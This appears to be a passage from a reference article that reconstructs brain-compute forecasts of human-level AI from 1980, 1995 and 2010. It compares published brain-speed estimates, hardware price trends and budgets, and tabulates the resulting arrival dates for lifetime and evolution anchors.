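| 1989 | Merkle | 2 × 10^15 (at most) | synapse operations | energy use | 1995 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10^16 | synapse operations | synapse count | 1995 |
| 1990 | Mead | 10^16 | "complex operations" | synapse count | 1995 |
| 1992 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | calculations | synapse count | 1995 |
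| 1996 | Freitas | 10^14 | bits | synapse count | 2010 |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | instructions | retina, scaled by volume | 2010 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10^17 | operations | synapse count | 2010 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10^14 to 10^15 | calculations | hearing and cerebellum, scaled up | 2010 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10^19 (at most) | calculations | detailed simulation | 2010 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 to 10^43 | FLOP/s | simulation at rising levels of detail | 2010 |

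Alan Turing's well-known figures of 1950 are missing because they concern the brain's storage, not its speed.

Merkle's range for the retina is wide because he estimated that the brain has between 10 billion and a trillion neurons. He also assumed that the retina repeats its work 100 times a second, while Moravec assumed ten. Overall, he concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

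The estimates use different units, and treating them all as FLOP/s adds errors. Freitas is the clearest example. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 bits per second, then divided by the 64 bits in each number a supercomputer processes to get about 10^12 FLOP/s. Someone using his estimate could pick either figure, and they differ by a factor of 100. The ranges below use each author's figure before any such conversion.

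The spread at each date should include only whole-brain estimates published since the previous test year, because a forecaster in 2010 would be unlikely to have relied on von Neumann's. The shift in the last column assumes an 18-month doubling time.

| Run | Lowest | Highest | Width in orders of magnitude | Midpoint on a log scale | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^13 | 2.5 | 2 × 10^12 | 12 years |
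| 1995 | 10^12 | 2 × 10^16 | 4.3 | 10^14 | 21 years |
| 2010, without detailed simulations | 10^14 | 10^17 | 3 | 3 × 10^15 | 15 years |
| 2010, with simulations up to 10^25 | 10^14 | 10^25 | 11 | 3 × 10^19 | 55 years |

The cut-off of 10^25 comes from an informal poll that Carlsmith describes, taken at a workshop on brain emulation. Most attendees seemed to think a working copy of a brain would need a level of detail that takes between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s to simulate. Attendees of such a workshop are not a random sample. Including the molecular simulation at 10^43 would widen the range to 29 orders of magnitude, or about 145 years, and the brain estimate would no longer constrain the date.

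The 1980 range is narrow mainly because very few people had published an estimate, and both its lowest and highest figures are based on neuron counts. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 overlaps only the top of the 1980 range, and his preferred estimate of 10^15 is 25 times the highest 1980 figure. Setting the 1980 forecast's spread from published disagreement will therefore make the forecast overconfident. The 1995 and 2010 ranges both include 10^15.

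Most of the early figures are low compared with Carlsmith's range. Von Neumann's is about two orders of magnitude below the bottom of the range, and Moravec's 10^12 from the 1970s is one order below. Moravec's 1988 figure is at the bottom, and Merkle's concluding range falls within Carlsmith's. Only Bostrom's 10^17 reaches the top. If 10^15 is about right, a 1980 run that used 10^12 would put hardware parity 15 years too early because of the brain estimate alone.

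The midpoint rises more than a thousandfold between the 1980 and 2010 runs. Even if hardware had followed its trend exactly, this rise would have made the forecast parity date about 15 years later over the three decades, or half a year later per year. Part of any drift in the forecast date therefore comes from changing estimates of the brain's computing power. The rise may not continue, since Carlsmith thought the arguments for numbers below his range were stronger than those for numbers above it.

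### Known weak points

Synapses change their strength with use, and much of what a person learns is probably stored in those changes. A plain synapse count includes the computation for each signal but not for the changes. Carlsmith cites a 2010 estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that starts from 10^15 synaptic operations a second, adds learning and some other details, and arrives at a minimum of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This sixtyfold increase delays parity by about nine years.

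The retina method leaves out learning as well, because an edge-detecting program does the same thing every time. Moravec's answer in 1998 was that manufacturers would train robots on factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, and then copy the result into every machine. If the robot needs 10^14 instructions per second, the factory supercomputer needs 10^17. His prediction is quite close to how companies train and sell AI models now, but it appeared too late for the 1995 run.

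Most of the counts ignore any processing in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. They treat a neuron as a simple device that adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't, which Moravec listed among his assumptions in 1976. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) argued that parts of a neuron process a good deal of information without the neuron firing, and he put the brain at about 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 100,000 times Merkle's synapse count, a gap equal to 25 years of hardware progress.

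Bostrom had considered a milder version of the worry in 1998. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and he estimated that tracking this would raise the computing power required by one order of magnitude and delay his forecast by three to five years. He didn't raise his estimate because he thought his other figures were already too high. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, though he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

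A more basic doubt is whether any count of operations captures what neurons do. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but according to Carlsmith, as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations. With so few neurons, computing power can hardly be the obstacle. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand completely. They found patterns in the data but didn't learn how the chip processes information. This makes it hard to be confident about which of a neuron's activities a count should include.

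Memory or communication may be a tighter limit than operations. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose account Carlsmith cites, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every synapse in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication as the number of network links a machine can follow each second. Converting that measure to FLOP/s, at the ratio found in a few existing computers, gives between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17, which is at or above the top of most of the early estimates.

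Thomas Donaldson raised these doubts in June 1989, in comments that Merkle (1989) quotes in a newsgroup reply. He said he might find reasons to think Merkle's figure was off by a factor of ten, but he called that trivial. He wanted to know what such a figure meant in the first place.

John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec at Stanford, had made a sharper objection in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough, and that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the power. McCarthy calculated from Moravec's numbers that a PDP-10, at 160 seconds for each of a thousand operations, could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that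 if only speed were missing, somebody should already be able to demonstrate brute-force vision, though slowly.

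## Hardware trends and budgets as they looked from each year

Hardware was the most predictable input to a brain-compute forecast. A forecaster who fitted a trend to several decades of past prices in 1980, 1995 or 2010 would have been roughly right about how much computing a dollar would buy in 2025. Budgets were much harder to predict. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers worked on cheaper and cheaper computers, but in recent years AI developers have raised their spending so fast that it matters more than the falling price of chips.

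### What counts as one operation

Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* measures computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), instead uses an index of how fast a machine completes standard tasks, on which a person calculating by hand scores one and a one-MIPS computer scores about 150 million. The paper equates one FLOP/s with roughly 475 points, so if that ratio holds for older machines, one FLOP is worth about three instructions. The TOP500 list, which has ranked the fastest supercomputers since 1993, counts FLOP on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits.

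Training a neural network doesn't need 16-digit precision, so chipmakers have added circuits that handle shorter numbers much faster. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts peak 32-bit speed against purchase price, excluding electricity and cooling, and notes that AI training often runs faster at lower precision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a 16-bit FLOP counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one.

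The choice of performance measure affects the growth rate as well as the starting level. AI Impacts found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every five years, while the same gain in FLOP/s per dollar took about 7.7 years. Over thirty years, these rates give six orders of magnitude for MIPS per dollar and just under four for FLOP/s per dollar.

The best-known historical charts are also less independent than they look. Much of Nordhaus's data comes from Moravec's 1988 book, and the source notes to Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*, list Moravec's data too, so agreement among the three is partly due to this shared source.

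### What a dollar bought

The best source for 1980 is Moravec's 1978 essay. He wrote that the largest scientific computers ran about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and sold for around $10 million, or ten instructions per second per dollar. He priced an LSI-11, a small processor, at under $500 in large quantities, plus $500 for memory. He thought this machine would be somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, which gives nearly 1,000 instructions per second per dollar, about 100 times as many as the large computers.

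The 1978 price looks far too low, and it covered only a processor and memory bought in bulk. Moravec's later account gives a price of $100,000 for a one-MIPS VAX minicomputer in the early 1980s and $1,000 per MIPS for a personal computer in 1990. At an 18-month doubling time, the difference between 10 and 1,000 instructions per second per dollar equals ten years of progress, so the 1980 run should test both values.

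Shortly before 1995, in June 1993, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list reached 59.7 billion FLOP/s. *Fast (past) evolution* reports that a smaller machine, the IBM SP2 at the Belgian university KU Leuven, ran at 4.25 billion FLOP/s, cost roughly a million euros in 1994 money, and ranked 198th on the list that November. At the same price per FLOP/s, the 1993 leader would have cost about €14 million. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) reports that personal computers reached 30 MIPS by 1995 and cost a few thousand dollars. Counting three instructions as one FLOP, they provided about as many FLOP/s for the money as the SP2.

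The 2010 figures have to be interpolated. In Nordhaus's comparison of a supercomputer with a Dell PC, the Dell offered about 1.1 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2004. In the KU Leuven comparison, a 2014 MacBook Air offered about 32 million per euro. Constant growth between the two gives close to 10 million in 2010. For the top machine, constant growth from the TOP500 leader of November 2006 (2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s) to Fugaku in 2020 gives about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2010. Using a 2014 laptop is technically hindsight, but a forecaster in 2010 could have found that year's price in a shop.

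| Run | Machine | Speed per second | Price | Per dollar or euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Largest scientific computers | 10^8 instructions | $10 million | 10 |
| 1980 | VAX, early 1980s | 10^6 instructions | $100,000 | 10 |
| 1980 | LSI-11 and memory, in bulk | just under 10^6 instructions | $1,000 | just under 1,000 |
| 1995 | TOP500 leader, June 1993 | 6 × 10^10 FLOP, 64-bit | about €14 million (estimate) | 4,000 |
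| 1995 | Personal computer | 3 × 10^7 instructions | a few thousand dollars | about 10,000 |
| 2010 | TOP500 leader (interpolated) | 2 × 10^15 FLOP, 64-bit | $200 million at PC prices per FLOP | 10^7 |
| 2010 | Personal computer (interpolated) | 10^10 FLOP, 64-bit | $1,000 | 10^7 |

### Fitting the trend

In 1978 Moravec plotted the price of a single electronic switch and found that, adjusted for gains in speed and reliability, it fell tenfold every five years, or by half every 18 months. Twenty years later he looked at whole computers and estimated that the computing available at a given cost had doubled every two years from the Second World War to 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

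Nordhaus's regression can be used to fit the same kind of trend from each starting year. It estimates how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing, including running costs, fell in each decade from 1945. He published it in 2007, but anyone could have compiled the machines and their prices earlier. Averaging his rates over the years before each run gives the two fits in the table below. The last column gives the pace that followed, measured from the large machine in 1978 and the personal computers in 1995 and 2010 to the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. It is adjusted for inflation and counts bits, as Epoch AI does, treating an instruction as 32 bits.

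| Run | Doubling time, all data since 1945 | Doubling time, last ten years | Doubling time that followed, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 22 months | 29 months | 17 months |
| 1995 | 19 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 2010 (data to 2006) | 18 months | 14 months | 16 months |

Fitting the long-run trend was clearly better than fitting only recent years in 1980 and 1995, and in 2010 the two were about equally good. A fit to the 1970s alone would have captured the one slow stretch since the war, when computing costs fell just 22% a year from 1975, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish. A fit to 1985 to 1995 would have captured the fastest stretch, when the computing a dollar buys doubled every 11 months. Extrapolating that rate to the end of 2025 overstates what a dollar buys almost a thousandfold.

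The last column somewhat overstates hardware progress, because Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets and prices the chip without the server around it. The chips are also a different product from the computers at the start of the series. The trend is slower for supercomputers and 64-bit FLOP. The doubling time was 20 months from ten instructions per dollar in 1978 to Fugaku's 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar in 2020, and about 23 months from the interpolated 2010 price to Fugaku. Even the 18-month trend would therefore have been too fast for a forecaster in 2010 who meant ordinary scientific computing.

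Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, argue that the cost of computation kept falling at its old pace until the mid-2010s and has fallen more slowly since. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that chip speed, measured in 16-bit floating-point operations per second, has grown 36% a year, with further gains from special number formats.

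Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of chips sold between 2023 and 2025 grew 49% a year, doubling every 20 months (90% confidence interval 17 to 28 months). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. So even a good recent series can give very different growth rates over short windows.

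Official statistics would have misled a forecaster more than any of these. The US government's price index for computers fell by about 20% a year between 1969 and 2004, after inflation, while Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computing fell by 51% a year. At those rates, computing per dollar doubles roughly every three and a half years and every 16 months, respectively. Part of the reason for the gap is that a modern computer does much more than compute. The processor accounted for $218 of the $809 cost of a Dell desktop in late 2005, and the rest of the machine was not getting cheaper nearly as fast.

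### Ten trillion operations per second

Moravec's 1988 book contains a forecast precise enough to check. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. The two dates together imply a ten-thousandfold fall in price over 20 years, or an 18-month doubling time. (Looking back in 2004, Moravec remembered the cheap machine as costing $10,000.)

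Moravec was right about the supercomputer. In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky writes that Moravec "just about nailed this part" and that the actual year was 2008, but it happened earlier. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers into a cluster called System X, for about $6 million. Moravec, who dates it to 2004, reports a benchmark result of over 10 trillion operations per second. By November 2006 the fastest machine in the world was 28 times faster, though it cost far more than $10 million.

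Yudkowsky doesn't explain his date, but it fits a narrower reading of the claim that counts only ready-made supercomputers. IBM's Blue Horizon, one such machine, had a list price of $50 million in 2002 and a speed of 1.7 trillion FLOP/s. At the same price per FLOP/s, 10 trillion FLOP/s would have cost about $300 million. If FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 18 months, the cost would fall to $10 million in about 2009. So 2008 is reasonable for a ready-made supercomputer and 2003 for a buyer willing to wire desktop computers together, and the forecast holds in both cases.

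Whether Moravec's $1,000 machine arrives on time depends on the type of operation. The average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 9 × 10^10 16-bit FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought nine times his target. Nvidia's V100, the graphics processor in Carlsmith's 2020 report, already met the target per dollar. But a single V100 cost about $10,000, and the chips in the 2025 average mostly cost tens of thousands of dollars each. For a complete computer doing 64-bit arithmetic, the 2014 MacBook Air is a better starting point, and it was about eight doublings short. At the pace between KU Leuven's supercomputer and that laptop, about 19 months per doubling, a €1,000 machine would reach the target around 2027. At 24 months per doubling, it would get there in late 2030, just missing Moravec's date.

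His 1978 forecast did much worse. He thought microprocessors were about to reach a mass market, and expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. A million dollars would then have bought nearly 10^12 instructions per second by 1988. Virginia Tech's System X, built in 2003, offered similar value about 15 years late. He had started from the LSI-11's bulk price and assumed a burst of progress on top of the trend. If he had started from the price of a large computer and applied his own 18-month trend without the burst, he would have got 2003.

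### Budgets

Moravec changed his assumptions about budgets far more than those about hardware. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which would spend a few billion dollars connecting a million small processors and match the brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project, but thought an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he based his forecast on a cheap machine, which moved the date to 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose tenfold over this period, but that accounts for only about five of the roughly 40 years' delay. Most of the rest came from assuming a smaller budget.

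Moravec had good reason to assume a lower budget. In the mid-1960s AI researchers used supercomputers that cost $10 million. In the 1970s they could get only $1 million machines, in the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and in the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. Each drop in price roughly cancelled a decade's progress in hardware. Moravec calculated that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the computer running a typical AI program stayed at about one MIPS, which he called barely the power of an insect.

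The price of a researcher's machine stopped falling after 1990, because a one-MIPS computer already cost only $1,000. The computing power available to individual AI programs then doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

A forecaster who assumed that AI would get the full benefit of hardware progress would therefore have been wrong for three of the previous five decades. Chess was the main exception. IBM, Cray and other companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved until one beat the world champion. Moravec suspected similar exceptions in oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where results were worth a lot of money.

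Until about 2010, the computation used to train AI systems grew roughly in line with hardware. After that, as Astral Codex Ten describes, the size of training runs grew faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar 1.49-fold. The product of these two rates is 5.2, so together they account for essentially all of the growth, with about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale coming from spending.

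If developers had kept their 2020 budgets, chips improving at that rate would have given them about 11 times as much computation by late 2026. They got nearly a thousand times that amount. With hardware performance doubling every 18 months, making up the difference would have taken another 15 years.

Spending also pushed the top machine above its old trend. The speed of the TOP500 leader grew 87% a year from 1993 to 2006, and 20 more years at that rate would give about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10^21 16-bit FLOP/s. That is about five times the trend if each of the TOP500's 64-bit operations counts as four 16-bit ones. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, that many H100s would cost $39 billion.

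Someone in 2010 would have had reasons not to expect this. Past AI budgets pointed the other way, and there was no dependable method for turning a much larger computer into a much better program, as the patchwork of models that won the Netflix Prize showed. Moravec had also published an economic argument against large budgets in 1998. He asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available cheaply. He concluded that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost less than a human worker, at a price of perhaps $1,000.

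The argument fails for a reason Moravec gave in the same paper. He described a factory supercomputer that trains one system to be copied into every robot, which spreads the cost of training across all the customers, but he didn't apply this to his estimate of what people would spend. A careful reader in 2010 could have combined the two passages and concluded that budgets would jump once AI products became worth selling, though the paper gave no way to tell when.

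By 2020 the rise in spending was clear enough to extrapolate. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson came close on willingness to spend and the price of computation, but left out the growing length of training runs.

The backtest from 2010 should keep its budgets flat, because letting them grow 3.5-fold a year would use hindsight. A forecaster who assumed that rate would also have to guess when the growth would stop, since a $10 million budget growing that fast passes $1 trillion in just over nine years.

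## What the method gives when run from each year

For the world's largest computer, the brain-speed anchor gives 2006 when run from 1980, 2010 from 1995, and "now" from 2010. For a $1,000 computer, it gives 2031, 2032 and 2037 for the same starting years. All the runs in this section are reconstructions made for this reference, and nobody published them at the time.

The backtests follow the rules for the main run. The brain estimate is the midpoint of the published figures, hardware follows the trend since 1945, budgets and software stay fixed, and AI arrives as soon as the hardware does. An instruction, a bit and a FLOP each count as one operation. Counting three instructions as one FLOP would move a forecast date by up to three years.

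The national project has $1 billion to spend. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, the machine runs a single job for 10^7 seconds, about four months. The wait is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time.

### From 1980

The whole-brain estimates in print in 1980 ran from von Neumann's 1.4 × 10^11 to Moravec's 4 × 10^13, with a geometric midpoint of about 2 × 10^12. Moravec's figure of 10^8 instructions per second for the largest scientific computers is about right. *A supercomputing journey inspired by curiosity*, a history by HPE, which bought the supercomputer maker Cray, gives 160 million FLOP/s for the Cray-1, the world's fastest machine from 1976 to 1982. Using the Cray-1's speed instead would make the dates about a year earlier. Such machines cost around $10 million, so in 1980 the $10 million buyer is also the buyer of the largest machine.

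| Buyer in 1980 | Operations per second | Gap to 2 × 10^12 | Doublings | Years at 22 months each | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10^4 | 2 × 10^8 | 27.6 | 50.6 | 2031 |
| $10 million (largest machine) | 10^8 | 20,000 | 14.3 | 26.2 | 2006 |
| $1 billion | 10^10 | 200 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 1994 |

The $1 billion machine is more realistic than it looks. Moravec's chart of computing power includes a wind-tunnel simulator that had been proposed for NASA but not yet designed. It would have been 100 times as powerful as the biggest existing machines.

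The next table again uses the largest machine but varies the brain estimate and the doubling time. The last two rows use estimates that nobody had published by 1980.

| Brain estimate | Doublings | Date at 18 months | Date at 22 months | Date at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^11 (von Neumann, 1958) | 10.5 | 1996 | 1999 | 2001 |
| 2 × 10^12 (midpoint) | 14.3 | 2001 | 2006 | 2009 |
| 4 × 10^13 (Moravec, 1976) | 18.6 | 2008 | 2014 | 2017 |
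| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988: leakage) | 16.6 | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, 2020: leakage) | 23.3 | 2015 | 2023 | 2027 |

Moravec's 1988 figure moves the date by only four years, from 2006 to 2010, because it falls inside the range already published. The choice between an 18-month and a 24-month trend moves it twice as far. Carlsmith's figure moves it by 16 years, to 2023.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 2 × 10^12 operations per second by 10^9 seconds to get 2 × 10^21 operations. Doing that many operations in 10^7 seconds takes a machine that runs at 2 × 10^14 operations per second, 100 times the brain-speed requirement. That is 6.6 more doublings, which makes every date 12 years later, so the largest machine reaches the requirement in 2018. If the tester also uses Carlsmith's estimate, the date becomes 2035, the middle of the three stand-in arrival dates. The 1980 run then matches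 that date exactly, but it uses two inputs from 2020, the lifetime anchor and Carlsmith's estimate.

The evolution anchor requires 10^41 operations, or 10^34 per second over 10^7 seconds. That is 10^26 times the speed available in 1980, a gap of 86.4 doublings, which takes 158 years to close and gives a date of 2138. Cotra published the 10^41 figure in 2020, so the same warning about leakage applies to the evolution dates from all three years.

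A careful forecaster in 1980 had reasons to doubt 2006. Starting from the bulk price of small processors, which bought 100 times as much computing per dollar, moves the $10 million date to 1994. Moravec also measured the brain in bits, and he rated a PDP-10 at up to ten bits per instruction. Converting his 4 × 10^13 bits to instructions would make the top of the range six years earlier.

Moravec's comparison assumed tightly hand-coded programs. He estimated that interpreted Lisp, a slower but more convenient way to write AI programs, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines. That adds 6 to 12 years to the forecast and gives a date between 2012 and 2018.

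In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy thought that existing computers might be enough for AI, but he was not sure that even a billion times their computing power would be. A billion PDP-10s execute 10^15 instructions per second, which the largest machine would reach in 2023 on the 22-month trend. A forecaster who took McCarthy seriously could therefore have defended any date from 1980 to well after 2023.

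### From 1995

By 1995 published estimates ranged from 10^12, the bottom of Merkle's retina range, to Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16. TOP500 (1995) ranked Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel first, at 170 billion FLOP/s. The other speeds come from the prices in the previous section. Each cell below gives the number of doublings and the date at 19 months per doubling.

| Buyer in 1995 | Operations per second | Lowest, 10^12 | Midpoint, 10^14 | Highest, 2 × 10^16 |
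|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10^7 | 16.6, 2021 | 23.3, 2032 | 30.9, 2044 |
| $10 million | 4 × 10^10 | 4.6, 2002 | 11.3, 2013 | 18.9, 2025 |
| Largest machine | 1.7 × 10^11 | 2.6, 1999 | 9.2, 2010 | 16.8, 2022 |
| $1 billion | 4 × 10^12 | already enough | 4.6, 2002 | 12.3, 2014 |

Changing the brain estimate moves each buyer's date by 22 or 23 years, and changing the buyer moves it by up to 30 years. A forecaster who fitted only the last ten years of prices, when compute per dollar doubled every 11 months, would have forecast 2003 for the largest machine and 2016 for the $1,000 one.

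One published figure would have extended the range much further. In *Byte* magazine in April 1985, John Stevens wrote that simulating ten milliseconds of a single retinal cell would take at least several minutes on a Cray supercomputer. Taking that as three minutes at the Cray-1's speed gives about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s per cell. A hundred billion such cells would need 3 × 10^23 FLOP/s, which the largest machine would reach in 2059. The rules exclude this estimate because Stevens gave no whole-brain figure. But a forecaster who believed that AI would have to copy neurons in that much detail could have cited him as a reason to expect it decades later than Moravec did.

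Merkle thought in 1989 that hardware would soon match his lower, retina-based estimate, because IBM was already building TF-1, a machine with a raw speed of 10^12 FLOP/s. The first computer to reach that speed was ASCI Red in 1997, according to Bell's *Supercomputers* (2015).

That date is a check on the hardware half of the 1995 forecast. TOP500 (2009) records that Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, became the first machine to reach 10^15 FLOP/s in June 2008. TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) reports that Japan's K computer was the first to pass 10^16.

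| Speed of the largest machine | Forecast from 1995 | Actual date | Forecast late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1999 | 1997 | 2 years |
| 10^15 | 2015 | 2008 | 7 years |
| 10^16 | 2020 | 2011 | 9 years |

All three hardware forecasts were too late. From 1995 to 2010 the speed of the largest machine doubled about every 13 months, much faster than price-performance, because owners kept spending more on the largest machines. Bell notes that Chinese, Japanese and US government money has supported all the fastest machines since ASCI Red. A forecaster in 1995 had little sign of this faster growth, since the speed of the TOP500 leader had doubled about every 19 months between June 1993 and late 1995, the same rate as the long-run trend.

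With the midpoint estimate, the lifetime anchor is 10^23 operations, which needs 10^16 operations per second. This adds about ten and a half years, so the forecast for the largest machine is 2020. The evolution anchor needs 75.6 doublings from the same machine's starting capacity, which gives 2115.

### From 2010

TOP500's *November 2010* (2010) ranks China's Tianhe-1A first, at 2.57 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That speed exceeded every estimate Moravec published, Merkle's energy bound of 2 × 10^15, and Kurzweil's 2005 estimates of 10^14 to 10^15 for matching the brain's abilities. The midpoint of the estimates used in this run is 3 × 10^15, which is 0.2 doublings above Tianhe-1A's speed, or four months at the 2010 rate of one doubling every 18 months.

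| Buyer in 2010 | Operations per second | Lowest, 10^14 | Midpoint, 3 × 10^15 | Highest, 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10^10 | 13.3, 2030 | 18.2, 2037 | 23.3, 2045 |
| $10 million | 10^14 | already enough | 4.9, 2017 | 10.0, 2025 |
| Largest machine | 2.57 × 10^15 | already enough | 0.2, 2010 | 5.3, 2018 |
| $1 billion | 10^16 | already enough | already enough | 3.3, 2015 |

For forecasters who meant the largest machine, the brain-speed anchor implies that human-level AI should exist now. By 2010 a forecaster could already see this prediction failing. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put the best supercomputers at a few percent of his 10^14 estimate for the brain. The fastest machine passed that figure by November 2006, and human-level AI didn't follow.

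A forecaster in 2010 could rescue the method by taking Bostrom's 10^17 for the brain, which gives 2018, by adding a ten-year delay, which gives 2020, or by switching to the lifetime anchor, which gives 2018 to 2020. The dates agree because each change has about the same effect as multiplying the requirement by 30 to 100, so their agreement is not evidence for any of them.

The lifetime calculation for a brain of 10^15 operations per second goes like this:

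1. 10^15 × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations in total.
2. 10^24 ÷ 10^7 seconds = 10^17 operations per second.
3. 10^17 ÷ 2.57 × 10^15 = 39, or 5.3 doublings.
4. 5.3 × 1.5 years = 7.9 years, which gives 2018.

Kurzweil had published the figure of 10^15 by 2010, as had Sandberg and Bostrom, so the backtest can use it. But it was only one of several figures, and it stands out today because Carlsmith later settled on it. With the midpoint of 3 × 10^15, the method requires 3 × 10^17 operations per second and gives 2020.

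This was a good forecast of hardware, since Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 2020. Astral Codex Ten puts GPT-3's training at about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, the leading training runs would have passed the lifetime total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about 2022, and by now they should use a few hundred times that much. Unless one of today's systems counts as human-level AI, the unadjusted lifetime anchor is also too low.

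The evolution anchor requires 10^34 operations per second, which is 3.9 × 10^18 times Tianhe-1A's speed. Reaching that speed would take 61.8 doublings, or 93 years, so the forecast is 2103. Yudkowsky's estimate of 10^43 total operations would move it to 2113.

### All the dates together

This table gives the midpoint date for every anchor and buyer, using the long-run hardware trend available in each year.

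| Run | Anchor | $1,000 | $10 million | Largest machine | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Brain speed | 2031 | 2006 | 2006 | 1994 |
| 1980 | Lifetime | 2043 | 2018 | 2018 | 2006 |
| 1980 | Evolution | 2163 | 2138 | 2138 | 2126 |
| 1995 | Brain speed | 2032 | 2013 | 2010 | 2002 |
| 1995 | Lifetime | 2042 | 2023 | 2020 | 2013 |
| 1995 | Evolution | 2137 | 2118 | 2115 | 2108 |
| 2010 | Brain speed | 2037 | 2017 | 2010 | already enough |
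| 2010 | Lifetime | 2047 | 2027 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2010 | Evolution | 2130 | 2110 | 2103 | 2100 |

The lifetime rows for 1980 and 1995 carry the hindsight warning explained earlier.

The dates drift much less than a forecast that is always "thirty years from now". For the largest machine, the brain-speed date moves four years and the lifetime date moves two. For a $10 million machine, the brain-speed date moves 11 years, a drift of 0.37. Higher brain estimates delay it by about 16 years, and hardware that improved faster than the 1980 trend brings it forward by about five.

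Run from 1980, 1995 and 2010, the lifetime anchor with a $1,000 machine gives 2043, 2042 and 2047. This is the closest the plain anchors come to the steady 2050 that a fictional spokesman in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* claims for Cotra's method. These results don't test that claim, because Cotra's method doesn't assume a $1,000 machine or use the lifetime anchor alone. They do show that a brain-compute forecast can stay fairly stable over thirty years.

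### How confident an honest forecaster would have been

If the brain estimate is too high or too low by two orders of magnitude, the forecast date shifts by 10 years at an 18-month doubling time and by 12 years at 22 months. Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec allows for an error of three orders of magnitude and gives a range of 2000 to 2020. On the 22-month trend that a forecaster could have fitted in 1980, an error that size shifts the date by 18 years, so the range around 2010 becomes 1992 to 2028.

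Treating the lowest and highest published brain estimates as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve turns the dates into distributions. For the 1980 run on the largest machine, the middle 80% of the distribution covers 1999 to 2014, and the chance that human-level AI would still not exist at the end of 2026 is about 0.02%. This confident forecast was badly wrong under the definitions that the stand-in dates use.

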